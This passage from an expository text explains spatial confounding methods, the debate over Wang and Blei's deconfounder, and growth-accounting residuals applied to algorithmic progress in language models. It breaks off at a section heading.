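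The surface may have removed an unmeasured confounder. Infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and a salty diet both raise the risk of stomach cancer. If either was more common in the east for reasons that also made the east poorer, the first model's estimate for poverty wrongly included its effect, and −0.02 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, the surface may have absorbed the effect of poverty itself. Socioeconomic status changes gradually across Slovenia, and a flexible smooth surface can fit anything that changes gradually. In that case −0.14 is closer.

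Infection might also be part of how poverty causes cancer, for instance because children in crowded homes infect one another. A surface that absorbed differences in infection would then remove a real effect of poverty, even though it had captured a cause of cancer.

The better fit is good evidence that cancer rates vary from place to place in ways the score does not capture, but both explanations predict that, so the fit does not help to choose between them. Page, Liu and colleagues (2017) show in *Estimation and Prediction in the Presence of Spatial Confounding* that when a covariate is correlated with a hidden spatial variable, the estimated coefficient is biased, yet predictions at new places can even be more accurate than they would be without the correlation.

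### Restricted spatial regression

Reich, Hodges and Zadnik proposed a way to keep the surface without losing the association. *Restricted spatial regression* splits the spatial effect into a part proportional to the covariate and a part uncorrelated with it, then sets the first part to zero. This makes the slope of the spatial effect on the covariate zero, so by the formula above, the new β equals the old one.

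The method therefore attributes to the score all the variation that the score and the surface could both explain. Nothing in the data supports that choice. A confounder is by definition correlated with the exposure, so a surface that must be uncorrelated with the exposure cannot adjust for confounding. If infection rather than poverty caused the excess in the east, restricted regression would still give −0.14.

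Restricted regression also tends to understate the uncertainty in that number. Suppose the surface accounts for three quarters of the variance that the score leaves unexplained. Restricted regression calculates the standard error of β from the remaining quarter, so its interval is only half as wide as that of a regression with no spatial effect. The interval should instead be wider than in the non-spatial regression, because neighbouring municipalities are not independent observations.

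Khan and Calder, in *Restricted Spatial Regression Methods* (2019), studied how often this leads to false findings, meaning cases where the true coefficient is zero but the 95% interval excludes zero. According to Pim and colleagues, Khan and Calder showed that restricted regression always makes this error more often than the non-spatial model does, even when there is no spatial confounding. Zimmerman and Ver Hoef reached a similar conclusion with different mathematics and called the method "bad statistical practice", though they found that it does little harm to spatial prediction.

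Bradley (2024) defends the method by arguing that its critics misread the coefficient. He interprets the coefficient as the combined effect of the covariate and whatever part of the spatial effect varies with it, and says an analyst who knows this can convert the results back into those of the ordinary spatial model. This is a fair defence of the algebra, and the combined effect is the useful quantity for forecasting cancer in a region where poverty and the factors that accompany it go together as they do in Slovenia. But Zadnik asked about poverty itself, and the combined effect does not separate poverty from those other factors.

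### Broad and fine variation

Whether the ordinary spatial model gets closer to the truth depends on the distances over which the exposure and the hidden causes vary. Paciorek worked this out in *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias and Precision of Spatial Regression Estimators* (2010). The mechanism is easiest to see by breaking the map of the exposure into patterns, from broad to fine, much like the waves in the maps of European genes. For each pattern k, let v be the exposure's variance at that scale and b the slope of the outcome on the exposure at that scale. Then

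estimate of β = Σ(w × v × b) / Σ(w × v)

In a regression without a spatial effect, every weight w is 1. In a spatial model, the weights differ:

w = λα / (λα + 1/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the random noise, λ is the strength of the smoothing, and α is the penalty on that pattern, which is small for broad patterns and large for fine ones. A smooth surface can follow a broad pattern with almost no penalty, so the pattern gets a weight near 0 and contributes little to the estimate of β. Fine patterns get weights near 1. With a spatial effect added, the estimate of β therefore comes mainly from comparing nearby places rather than places across the whole country.

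Suppose that an exposure has no effect at all, and that half of its variance is broad and half is fine. A hidden cause shifts the slope by −0.2 at whatever scale the two are correlated. With weights of 0.1 for the broad pattern and 1 for the fine one, the estimates are:

| Scale at which the hidden cause and the exposure are correlated | Without spatial effect | With spatial effect |
|---|---|---|
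| Broad | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Fine | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Both | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The true value is 0 in every row. The spatial effect greatly reduces the error in the first row, nearly doubles it in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third. All three rows match Paciorek's results. Spatial adjustment reduces bias when the confounded part of the exposure varies over longer distances than the unconfounded part, and increases bias when it varies over shorter distances.

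Page and colleagues show that the bias is exactly ρσ_z/σ_x when the hidden cause and the exposure have the same spatial structure. Here ρ is the correlation between the two, σ_z is the standard deviation of the hidden cause's contribution to the outcome, and σ_x is the standard deviation of the exposure. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal, the bias adds 0.5 to the coefficient, however carefully the analyst models the spatial effect. Page and colleagues also calculated the bias on a map of Missouri's 114 counties for exposures and hidden causes with different spatial structures, and found that it changed a lot with the structure of either one.

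In Slovenia the socioeconomic score varies mostly over large areas, and the spatial model gives variation at that scale little weight. The estimate of −0.02 therefore depends mainly on whether municipalities that are richer than their neighbours have less cancer. Pim and colleagues reanalysed the data, split the association by scale, and found most of it in the broad patterns. The coefficients for fine patterns were very uncertain because the score varies so little at that scale.

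That gives some support to the view that the original association was too strong. The interval from the spatial model extends only to −0.10, so the local comparisons are hard to reconcile with an effect of −0.14 but compatible with one of −0.08. But local comparisons can also understate the effect. If the score measures each municipality's living standards with some error, that error is largest relative to the small differences between neighbours, and it pulls the local slope towards zero. Poverty might also act regionally, for example through the quality of the nearest hospital. Neighbours would then share most of the effect, and a comparison between them would miss it.

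### Spatial+

Dupont, Wood and Augustin turned local comparison into a procedure in *Spatial+* (2022). The method first fits a smooth spatial surface to the exposure and keeps the residuals. For Slovenia, these are how much richer or poorer each municipality is than expected for its part of the country. The method then models the outcome using these residuals and a spatial surface.

To see why this can work, let f_x be the smooth part of the exposure, r the residual, and f the combined effect of the smooth hidden causes. The true model is

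y = βx + f + noise = β(f_x + r) + f + noise = βr + (f + βf_x) + noise

The coefficient on the residual r is still β. If the hidden causes are smooth, r is almost unrelated to them, so the estimate should be nearly unbiased. However, the second stage doesn't use any information about β that the broad pattern of the exposure might contain. Spatial+ treats shared variation in the opposite way to restricted regression, which attributes all of it to the exposure.

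When Pim and colleagues applied Spatial+ to Slovenia, the estimated effect of the socioeconomic score shrank almost to nothing. They attribute this to how little of the score remained once the first stage had removed its broad pattern. (Their ordinary spatial model reduced the effect only moderately, which is hard to square with the fall from −0.14 to −0.02 in 2006. They do not discuss the discrepancy, but different priors for the spatial effect could produce one.)

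### The dispute over bias

Donegan disputes that spatial models need fixing. In *Are spatial regressions 'significantly biased'?*, a blog post that accompanies his 2025 article in *Geographical Analysis*, he argues that the literature on spatial confounding has ignored a century of work on *spatial autocorrelation*, the tendency of nearby values to be alike. He thinks this literature misreads a 1993 paper by Clayton, Bernardinelli and Montomoli, which used the phrase "confounding by location" in a study of lung cancer in Sardinia. In Donegan's reading, Clayton and colleagues warned that estimates are easily confounded when analysts *fail* to adjust for autocorrelation, and they recommended spatial models as the remedy. Later authors, including Dupont and colleagues, instead cite the paper as the first warning that spatial effects can distort the estimate of a covariate's effect.

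Donegan also ran a simulation on a 12-by-12 grid. The exposure and the unexplained part of the outcome were both autocorrelated but independent of each other, so any overlap between their patterns was due to chance. The true coefficient was 0.5. He analysed 200 simulated data sets with ordinary regression, a spatial autoregressive model, Spatial+, and *pre-whitening*, which subtracts a share of the neighbours' values from both variables before comparing them. In a postscript he repeated the simulation with an omitted, spatially patterned confounder.

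| Method | Average estimate, no confounder | Typical error, no confounder | Average estimate, omitted confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.07 |
| Pre-whitening | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| Spatial autoregressive model | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| Spatial+ | 0.43 | 0.077 | 0.11 |

Without a confounder, ordinary regression was right on average, but its standard errors were too small. They averaged 0.025, while its typical error was 0.038. The spatial autoregressive model was also right on average, with smaller errors and accurate standard errors. Only Spatial+ was biased. Donegan concludes that "spatial confounding", in the sense of a general bias in spatial regression, does not exist.

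The first half of his case is convincing. If an exposure and the other causes of an outcome merely happen to have similar maps, an ordinary spatial model is sound and does better than ignoring geography. His evidence against Spatial+ is weaker than it looks. Donegan explains the 0.43 only tentatively, but his set-up suggests a specific explanation. A spatial autoregressive model in effect subtracts a share of the neighbours' values from every variable in it. Donegan's version of Spatial+ has already subtracted that share from the exposure, so the exposure is filtered twice and the outcome only once. With his settings, this alone would lower the expected estimate from 0.5 to about 0.44. The result is therefore better evidence about pairing Spatial+ with an autoregressive model than about the version Dupont and colleagues proposed, which uses a flexible smooth surface.

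In the postscript, with a real confounder, every method gave estimates that were far off, and Spatial+ did no better than the ordinary spatial model, which is awkward for both sides. Donegan notes that the bias can be large or small, positive or negative, depending on the settings, and his own settings explain its size here. Setting aside what each cell inherits from its neighbours, the confounder supplied about 80% of the exposure's variance from cell to cell, and it entered the outcome with a coefficient of −0.5. A purely local comparison should give about 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is close to what he found. The confounder varied too finely for any smooth surface to absorb, as in the second row of the table on scale.

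Much of the disagreement arises because "spatial confounding" has two meanings. Khan and Berrett, in *Re-thinking Spatial Confounding in Spatial Linear Mixed Models* (2023), distinguish a problem in the analysis model, where the covariate and the spatial effect have similar maps, from a problem in how the data arose, where an unmeasured cause of the outcome is correlated with the exposure. The two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions about whether anything needs fixing. Donegan's main simulation includes only the similar maps, and his postscript adds the unmeasured cause. Khan and Berrett find that ordinary spatial models improve coefficient estimates in most cases, so their position is closer to Donegan's than to that of researchers who devise new corrections.

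### When more data would settle it

Dupont, Marques and Kneib (2023) trace the bias in spatial models to smoothing. A model has to smooth its spatial surface to avoid fitting noise, so the surface cannot follow a confounder completely, and part of the confounder's effect ends up in β. Setting λ to zero in the formula for the weights gives every spatial pattern a weight of zero, so β is estimated only from variation in the exposure that no surface could follow. This removes the bias but also most of the precision.

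Gilbert, Ogburn and Datta (2024) show that a standard spatial estimator converges on the true coefficient as data accumulate, even if the analyst has specified the spatial effect wrongly. This requires some of the variation in exposure to be non-spatial. In related work, Gilbert and colleagues give the conditions for reading the coefficient causally. The hidden confounder must be a function of location, so that everyone in the same place has the same value, and every level of exposure must be possible in every place.

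Datta and Stein (2025) found a limit for exposures that have no such non-spatial part. If the exposure is smoother than the confounder by more than half the number of dimensions, no estimator converges on the true coefficient, however densely one samples the area. On a two-dimensional map the limit is 1, which roughly means that the exposure surface can be differentiated one more time than the confounder surface.

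These conditions are hard to meet in Slovenia. The socioeconomic score varies smoothly across the country, municipalities as rich as the western ones are very rare in the east, and nobody can sample more municipalities between the existing ones. Data on individuals would help, since rich and poor people live in the same town. But researchers would also have to assume that the hidden causes are the same for rich and poor, and infection and diet may well differ between the two groups.

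The conclusion always depends on an assumption about the scale at which something unmeasured varies. *A spectral adjustment for spatial confounding* (Guan, Page and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that confounding fades away at the finest scales, and estimates the effect there. It acknowledges that analysts can't generally verify that no confounders are missing. An epidemiologist can argue that diet varies by region rather than by village, but can't confirm this from the cancer counts.

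### The methods on real data

Pim and colleagues ran the main methods on six real data sets. Besides Slovenia, they report the following:

| Outcome and covariate | Adding an ordinary spatial effect | Restricted regression | Spatial+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip cancer in Scotland; share of workers in farming, fishing and forestry | Weaker, less certain | Close to non-spatial estimate | Close to ordinary spatial estimate |
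| Lung cancer in Pennsylvania; smoking | Weaker, interval may include zero | Closer to non-spatial estimate | Closer to non-spatial estimate |
| Dowry deaths in Uttar Pradesh; a socioeconomic measure | Weaker, no longer distinguishable from zero | Close to non-spatial estimate | Shrunk further towards zero |
| Tree growth; age of tree | No real change | No real change | No real change |
| Tree growth; minimum temperature in May | Still weak and uncertain | Clearly different from zero | Clearly different from zero |
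| Malaria in Gambia; greenness of vegetation and use of mosquito nets | Weaker, intervals include zero | Still significant | Weaker, intervals include zero |

Restricted regression mostly gives the same result as the non-spatial model, as the algebra implies. Its apparently new result for the effect of May temperature on trees could come from an interval that is too narrow. Spatial+ follows no such pattern. It agreed with the ordinary spatial model in Scotland and Gambia but moved back towards the non-spatial estimate in Pennsylvania.

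Nobody knows the true coefficients in these data sets, so the comparison cannot show which method is more accurate. The Pennsylvania data come closest to a test, because overwhelming evidence from other studies shows that smoking causes lung cancer. When adding a spatial effect makes smoking look doubtful as a cause, the spatial effect has most likely absorbed part of the effect of smoking. No comparable evidence establishes the size of the socioeconomic effect in Slovenia.

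### What a good adjustment requires of the surface

Even if the conditions did hold in Slovenia and −0.02 was the right answer, the surface need not correspond to any single cause. Gilbert and colleagues require the confounder to be a function of location, and a sum of such functions is also a function of location. A surface that follows the combined effect of infection, diet and medical care would therefore adjust for all three, just as one number per pupil adjusted for help at home and anxiety. The summary claim is enough for estimating β. With Spatial+, the surface is a mixture by design, because it contains βf_x, the broad part of poverty's own effect, along with the hidden causes.

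An adjustment can also fail when the confounder is a single variable. The confounder in Donegan's postscript was single and well defined, but every spatial method failed to remove it because it varied too much from cell to cell. So whether an adjustment succeeds is poor evidence of whether the term represents one cause or many.

Even if adding infection rates to the Slovenian model flattened the surface, an epidemiologist could not tell from the model whether infection was a confounder or a consequence of poverty. The −0.02 would be the effect of poverty on stomach cancer only if infection was a confounder.

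## A latent variable used as a stand-in for every shared confounder: the deconfounder

The spatial surface in Slovenia could adjust for a mixture of hidden causes only if those causes varied smoothly across the map, and many data sets have no spatial locations. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed looking for signs of hidden confounders in the way many possible causes occur together. Their method, the *deconfounder*, fits a latent variable to the causes and then adjusts for it as if it were a measured confounder. The method drew criticism before a journal published the paper in 2019.

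### From many causes to one substitute

Wang and Blei's main example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Every actor is a possible cause, recorded as present or absent. Producers cast action stars in action films, which tend to earn more than other films anyway, so genre is a confounder. The usual remedy is to list the confounders, measure them and assume that none is missing, which nobody can check. The deconfounder replaces the list with four steps:

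1. Record many causes for each unit, in this case the cast of each film.
2. Fit a factor model to the casts alone, leaving out revenue. The model gives each film a latent variable Z, usually several numbers long. Among films with the same Z, one actor's presence should carry no information about another's.
3. Check the model. Hide some entries in each cast, fit the model to the rest, and simulate the hidden entries. The score is the share of simulated entries that the model finds less probable than the real ones. A score near 0.5 is ideal, and Wang and Blei accept anything above 0.1, a threshold they call subjective.
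4. Estimate Z for each film, and regress revenue on the cast and this *substitute confounder* together.

The justification is that a confounder shared by several causes makes them correlate. Suppose half of all films are action films, and two actors each appear in 20% of action films, independently of each other, and in no other films. Each appears in 10% of all films, so by chance they would share 1% of films. They share 2%, because they appear together in 4% of action films and action films are half of the total. Among action films alone, 4% is the overlap expected by chance, so the correlation disappears.

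Suppose that actors' appearances are uncorrelated among films with the same Z. If Z lacked a shared confounder, that confounder would make those appearances correlated. Wang and Blei conclude that Z must contain every shared confounder.

The argument does not cover a *single-cause confounder*, which affects the outcome and only one of the causes. If one actor has an agent who is good at spotting hits, the agent's influence does not show up in how other actors appear together. Wang and Blei therefore assume that the analyst has measured all such confounders. They consider this weaker than assuming that every confounder has been measured, and more plausible when there are many causes. But whether a confounder is shared depends on the data set. A famous director's reputation affects many actors, but it becomes a single-cause confounder if only one of them is in the data.

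### Actors and box-office revenue

Wang and Blei used data on 2,828 films and 901 actors, each of whom appeared in at least five films. They tried four factor models, each with 50 latent dimensions. One failed the check with a score below 0.01. The others passed with scores of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15, not far above the threshold.

Fifty dimensions can hold a mixture of genre, budget, franchise, language and much else, since all of these affect which actors appear together. The method doesn't require anyone to identify what is in the mixture. Wang and Blei say they do not assume the latent variable reflects anything real, so they are making a summary claim. Rotation doesn't matter here either, because a linear adjustment gives the same result however the axes are rotated.

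After the adjustment, Arnold Schwarzenegger, Robert De Niro and Brad Pitt dropped out of the 25 actors with the largest estimated contributions, while Owen Wilson and Cate Blanchett entered. The casts whose estimated contributions fell most included those of all the X-Men, Avengers and Ocean's films. Wang and Blei took this as a sign that the latent variable had captured whether a film belonged to a series, which affects both casting and revenue but was not in the data.

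Nobody knows the true effects of actors, so Wang and Blei tested predictions for unusual films. They held out 10% of the non-English films and, separately, 10% of the films from less common genres. In both tests the deconfounder predicted revenue better than a regression on casts alone and better than one that adjusted for recorded covariates. On a random sample of films it did slightly worse than the regression on casts alone. One would hope for this pattern from a causal model, but the evidence is indirect. Producers chose the casts of the unusual films too, so predicting those films' revenue well does not show what would happen if somebody replaced an actor.

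### One set of data, several sets of effects

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that even a perfect factor model of the causes can leave their effects undetermined. A small version of his argument can borrow a setting from Wang and Blei's *Multiple Causes* (2019), in which foods are possible causes of body fat and lifestyle is the hidden confounder. Take three foods. Let U be lifestyle, with variance 1, and let a person's intake of each food be

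A = U + individual variation

where the individual variation also has variance 1 and is independent for each food. Body fat is

Y = β(A1 + A2 + A3) + γU + noise

The best guess of U from the three intakes is (A1 + A2 + A3)/4, and it leaves a variance of 1/4 in U unexplained. A regression of body fat on the foods therefore finds a slope of β + γ/4 for each food and an unexplained variance of γ²/4 plus the noise. Suppose the slope is 1 and the unexplained variance is 5. All three of these accounts produce exactly those figures:

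| Account | Effect of each food (β) | Weight of lifestyle (γ) | Variance of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Foods have no effect | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Lifestyle hides half of the effect | 2 | −4 | 1 |

If all the random terms follow normal distributions, no amount of data on food and body fat can distinguish these accounts, even though the factor model is correct in every row and there are no single-cause confounders. Checking the factor model doesn't help, because the check uses only the intakes, which are the same in each row. In D'Amour's numerical example, the data could not rule out effects with the opposite sign from the true ones, or effects nearly twice as large.

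Part of the problem in that example is that the factor model does not fix the scale of U. D'Amour's other counterexample avoids this problem by using yes-or-no variables, for which the factor model has only one solution. Suppose that action films make up 30% of all films but 50% of films with a certain cast, and that half the films with that cast are hits. The data determine both 50% figures but not how many of the cast's hits are action films, because genre is unobserved. If every film had this cast, 30% would be hits if the cast's hits are all action films, and 70% would be if none of them are.

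More actors would make it easier to infer the genre from the cast. But once the cast fully determines the genre, no cast occurs in two genres, so nobody can compare the same cast across genres. This violates *overlap*, also called *positivity*, which requires every combination of causes to be possible at every level of the confounder. D'Amour proved more generally that, without assumptions about the form of the relationship between outcome, causes and confounder, either there is no confounding or the data cannot determine the full effects of the causes.

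He also fitted a model to 15,000 simulated observations, using a weak penalty of the kind analysts routinely add for stability. The choice of penalty determined where in the possible range the estimate fell. The problem largely went away when he added two *proxies*, extra variables that the confounder affects but that have no causal link to the causes or the outcome.

### The right contents and nothing else

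In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) objected to the central argument. A latent variable that makes the causes independent of each other may still miss a shared confounder, and it may contain things an analyst should not adjust for.

Their later note, *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), gives a short example of a missed confounder. In film terms, suppose that half of all scripts have good prospects. Producers hire exactly one of two actors for a good script and either both or neither for a poor one, choosing by coin toss in each case. The two actors' appearances are negatively correlated among good scripts and positively correlated among poor ones. These correlations cancel, so all four combinations are equally common and there is no correlation for a factor model to explain. Yet films with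 exactly one of the actors will earn more, even if neither actor affects revenue, because the script's prospects affect both casting and revenue.

Such exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence among 901 actors. Ogburn and colleagues called a similar example in their earlier comment pathological, although they expected counterexamples to be the rule. The example still refutes the claim that independence among the causes guarantees complete adjustment. In practice, the greater danger is probably that the latent variable captures more than shared confounders.

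Doctors may prescribe one medicine to treat the side effects of another. The two medicines then correlate because one leads to the other, and a latent variable that removes the correlation has to include the side effect. But the side effect is also part of how the first medicine affects the patient's health. Adjusting for it removes that part of the effect, so the estimate may be too high or too low. The same could happen with films if signing one star persuades others to join.

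Wang and Blei had argued that the latent variable cannot pick up consequences of the causes, because the factor model is fitted without the outcome. Ogburn and colleagues replied that it can still pick up a consequence of one cause if that consequence correlates with the shared confounder. Advertising would be an example, if studios spend more on it both for action films and for films with a certain star. Ogburn and colleagues also warned that adjusting for a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect, can create a correlation between those two and so introduce new confounding.

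The latent variable has to include whatever creates a misleading association between cast and revenue, and exclude whatever the cast itself brings about. Like the surface in Slovenia, it can represent more than one thing. Budget, for example, is hard to classify because a studio's decision to make an expensive film affects whom it can hire, but the stars' fees are also part of the budget. Even an analyst who doesn't want to name the latent variable needs to know what it includes, and can't learn this from the casts alone.

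Genetics is a more favourable case. Geneticists routinely adjust for principal components of people's genotypes when looking for variants that affect a trait, and Wang and Blei count this as a form of the deconfounder. In one of their simulations, with 5,000 people and 100,000 variants, the adjustment reduced the typical error in the estimated effects by about 17%. Ogburn and colleagues agree that such methods can work here, because shared ancestry produces the same structure in the variants and in the trait. The components can be useful for adjustment even if they are poor evidence of a particular migration.

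### The replies and the added assumptions

Wang and Blei answered D'Amour in the paper itself. His result, they wrote, concerns the average outcome under a given set of causes, whereas they estimate other quantities and make further assumptions. One of these, later called *pinpointing*, is that the causes determine the substitute confounder exactly, as they might when there are very many of them. The food example violates it, since three intakes leave a quarter of the variance in lifestyle unexplained. Given pinpointing, Wang and Blei offer three results:

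- The effect of changing all the causes is recoverable if the substitute works like membership of a group, staying constant over ranges of the causes, and if its effect simply adds to theirs.
- The effect of changing some of the causes is recoverable if those causes satisfy overlap.
- The effect of exchanging one complete set of causes for another is recoverable if both sets have the same substitute value. A producer could ask what a James Bond film would earn with the cast of the Bourne films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*, which is not a spy film.

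In *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), Imai and Jiang welcomed Wang and Blei's paper for opening a new line of research, but warned that these conditions might severely limit where researchers can apply the method.

In their reply to Ogburn and colleagues, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei accept that there must be no unmeasured single-cause confounders and that the adjustment makes estimates less precise. They do not recommend the method when causes affect one another, but they maintain that its foundations are intact.

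A few months later, Wang and Blei (2020) restated the theory in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*. They adopted Imai and Jiang's more exact version of the assumption about single-cause confounders, which requires a single smallest variable that makes all the causes independent and also suffices to remove the confounding. They argued that the published counterexamples no longer apply when this assumption and pinpointing both hold.

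Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are sufficient, but found the result unsurprising, since it means that a factor model can recover a confounder that follows a factor model and is determined exactly by the causes. They also argued that the new assumptions undermine the theorems in the original paper. Those theorems use quantities such as the average revenue of films with a given cast and a given value of Z. If the cast determines Z, no film can have the cast of *Shawshank* and the Z of a spy film, so the average revenue of such films is undefined.

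### Comparison with ordinary regression

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, asked what the latent variable adds to a regression that includes all the causes. In the food example, the estimate of lifestyle is (A1 + A2 + A3)/4. Because this is a combination of variables already in the regression, adding it contributes no information and leaves the regression without a unique solution. The deconfounder papers avoided this problem by penalising large coefficients or by adding random noise to the substitute. Grimmer and colleagues proved that, as the number of causes grows, both versions approach the right answer only under conditions where ordinary regression does too.

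The food example shows why ordinary regression can work. With m foods, each food's slope is β + γ/(m + 1). If γ is 4, the error is 1 with three foods and 0.04 with 99. But the error shrinks this way only if every added food depends on lifestyle about as strongly as the first three did. Grimmer and colleagues call a condition of this kind *strong infinite confounding* and show that pinpointing requires it. It is much stronger than ruling out single-cause confounders, since a confounder that affects only ten causes also violates it. In a version of D'Amour's example where both the dependence on the confounder and the effects weaken as causes are added, the error remains the same fraction of the effect however many causes there are.

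Even in the good case, the small errors for 99 foods add up to almost 4, so a prediction about raising every intake at once is still badly wrong. The guarantee only covers changing a few causes, such as replacing one actor rather than the entire cast.

Geneticists often estimate the effect of one variant at a time, adjusting for the latent variable but leaving out the other variants. Grimmer and colleagues found that this requires another assumption, for example that the omitted variants' effects average to zero and are unrelated to how strongly the confounder influences those variants. Such an assumption is easier to accept for genetic variants, most of which may have no effect on a given trait, than for actors.

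Grimmer and colleagues also reran all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, and neither method reliably beat the other. They attribute the difference from the original results largely to more stable estimation and a wider range of settings. One original study had reported a single simulated sample of 1,000 patients, and they repeated it 1,000 times. In the linear designs, the deconfounder did better only where its biases happened to cancel, which depends on quantities an analyst would not know. The predictive check did not reliably identify the cases where the deconfounder worked.

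In the film data, both the deconfounder and ordinary regression estimated the largest effect for Stan Lee, the comics writer who makes cameos in Marvel films. His appearances, about 200 seconds in total, supposedly multiplied revenue more than eightfold and contributed $15.5 billion. The latent variable lowered the estimates for the Avengers casts but did not remove the effect of being a Marvel film. Adjusting for budget, the kind of shared confounder the latent variable should have captured, gave far more reasonable results. Grimmer and colleagues conclude that neither the deconfounder nor ordinary regression can replace measuring confounders.

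### Identification results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work recovers the effects by assuming more about the confounder or the outcome. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (2025) uses a linear model with at least 2q + 1 causes for q hidden confounders. Three foods and one lifestyle meet that requirement, so it cannot be enough by itself. The paper adds further conditions, including a version that allows some causes to be unconfounded. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) assumes a confounder with a fixed number of categories and at least three causes that are independent within each category. This resembles D'Amour's yes-or-no example, but the paper also assumes a form for the outcome model, which supplies the information missing from that example.

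*Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) applies the deconfounder to maps by treating the exposures of a place and its neighbours as several causes with a common source. It assumes that the hidden confounder varies smoothly, much as the spatial models for Slovenia did, and argues that this assumption makes recovering the confounder more plausible but does not guarantee it. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) looks for a score that is good enough for adjustment, without trying to recover the confounder itself.

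According to *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026), deconfounder methods still generally lack guarantees that hold without such restrictions, because the same variables cannot serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the causes whose effects one wants to estimate. *Multiple Causes* divides these roles by using some causes as proxies to help identify the effects of others. In the food example, knowing beforehand that one of the three foods has no effect on body fat would be enough. Its slope of 1 would then be due entirely to confounding, so γ would have to be 4, and the other two foods would have no effect either.

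## Progress measured as what is left over: productivity and AI algorithms

Economists cannot observe technical progress directly, so they calculate it by subtraction. Robert Solow set out the standard method, *growth accounting*, in 1957. Let Y be a country's output, K its capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L the hours its people work, and A everything else that affects how much they produce. If output is A times some function of K and L, and capital and labour each earn what they add to output, then

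growth in A = growth in Y − s × (growth in K) − (1 − s) × (growth in L)

where s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 4% in a year, capital by 5% and hours by 1%, and capital's share is 0.3. Capital accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.8. Economists call this remainder the *Solow residual*, or growth in *total factor productivity*.

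Solow's own calculation, for the United States from 1909 to 1949, left about seven eighths of the growth in output per hour in the remainder. He called the remainder technical change, but warned that he meant any shift in what the economy could produce from given inputs, including the effects of better education. Moses Abramovitz, who had done a similar calculation a year earlier, called it a measure of our ignorance. Both found that capital and labour, as they measured them, grew too slowly to account for the growth in output, but neither observed progress directly.

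Later economists shrank the remainder by measuring the inputs better. An hour of work by a trained engineer usually adds more than an hour by a school leaver, so economists adjusted for labour quality. If better education makes each hour in the example worth 1% more every year, labour's contribution rises to 1.4 points and the remainder falls from 1.8 to 1.1. Capital quality matters too, since a new computer does far more than an old one that cost the same. Utilisation explains some of the swings in the remainder, because a factory left idle in a recession still counts as capital. Economists also separated out misallocation, because output rises when workers and machines move from badly run firms to well-run ones, even without new inventions.

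Hulten (2000), in *Total Factor Productivity*, accepts that the residual is a measure of ignorance with ample room for measurement error. It can miss improvements in product quality, and it leaves out the environmental damage from growth. He still defends it as a simple and consistent framework for organising data on growth that has guided much economic measurement. His defence requires only that the residual work as a summary, since a bookkeeping framework is useful whether the residual reflects one mechanism or several.

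### A yearly term in a scaling law

Researchers measure progress in AI algorithms in much the same way, with training compute in place of capital and labour. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes to train a model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a *scaling law*, a formula that links a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learns from:

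L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants.

Ho and colleagues then let the effective size of the model and of its training text grow at constant rates g and h, with t standing for the years since some starting date:

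L = E + a/(N·e^(gt))^α + b/(D·e^(ht))^β

If g is 0.5, a model built one year later performs as if it had e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so *effective compute* grows at the rate g + h, on top of any growth in real compute. If effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles three times in 24 months, or once every 8 months.

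They fitted many versions of this formula to more than 200 published results on standard collections of text, from models released between 2012 and 2023. Across the versions, the median doubling time was 7.5 months, or about a threefold gain each year. The 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 22.5 months, compared with 5 to 14 months in an earlier version of the paper. Extrapolating the median rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute budgets grew more, by about a million-fold.

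### What the yearly term takes up

The formula includes only model size, the amount of text and the date, so the yearly term captures whatever else made later models better for their size. That includes new network designs and training methods, but also cleaner text, more careful tuning and perhaps more favourable ways of scoring the models. Ho and colleagues say they cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. They also never saw a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models in their data.

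The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this could badly distort the estimate. If the laboratories with better methods also train larger models, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to size, just as the tutoring slope included part of the effect of help at home. Anson Ho later reviewed the evidence in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and called the objection a potentially devastating rebuttal of his own paper. The bias could go either way, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

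The fit also did little to show what form progress takes. In the main version of the formula, algorithmic progress has the same effect as a larger budget, and the exponents α and β stay the same from year to year. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, so that newer methods gain more from each increase in size. These versions predicted held-out results almost as well. The choice of version greatly affects what the 22,000 means, because a year's progress helps a small model about as much as a large one only in the main version.

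### Accounting for the 22,000

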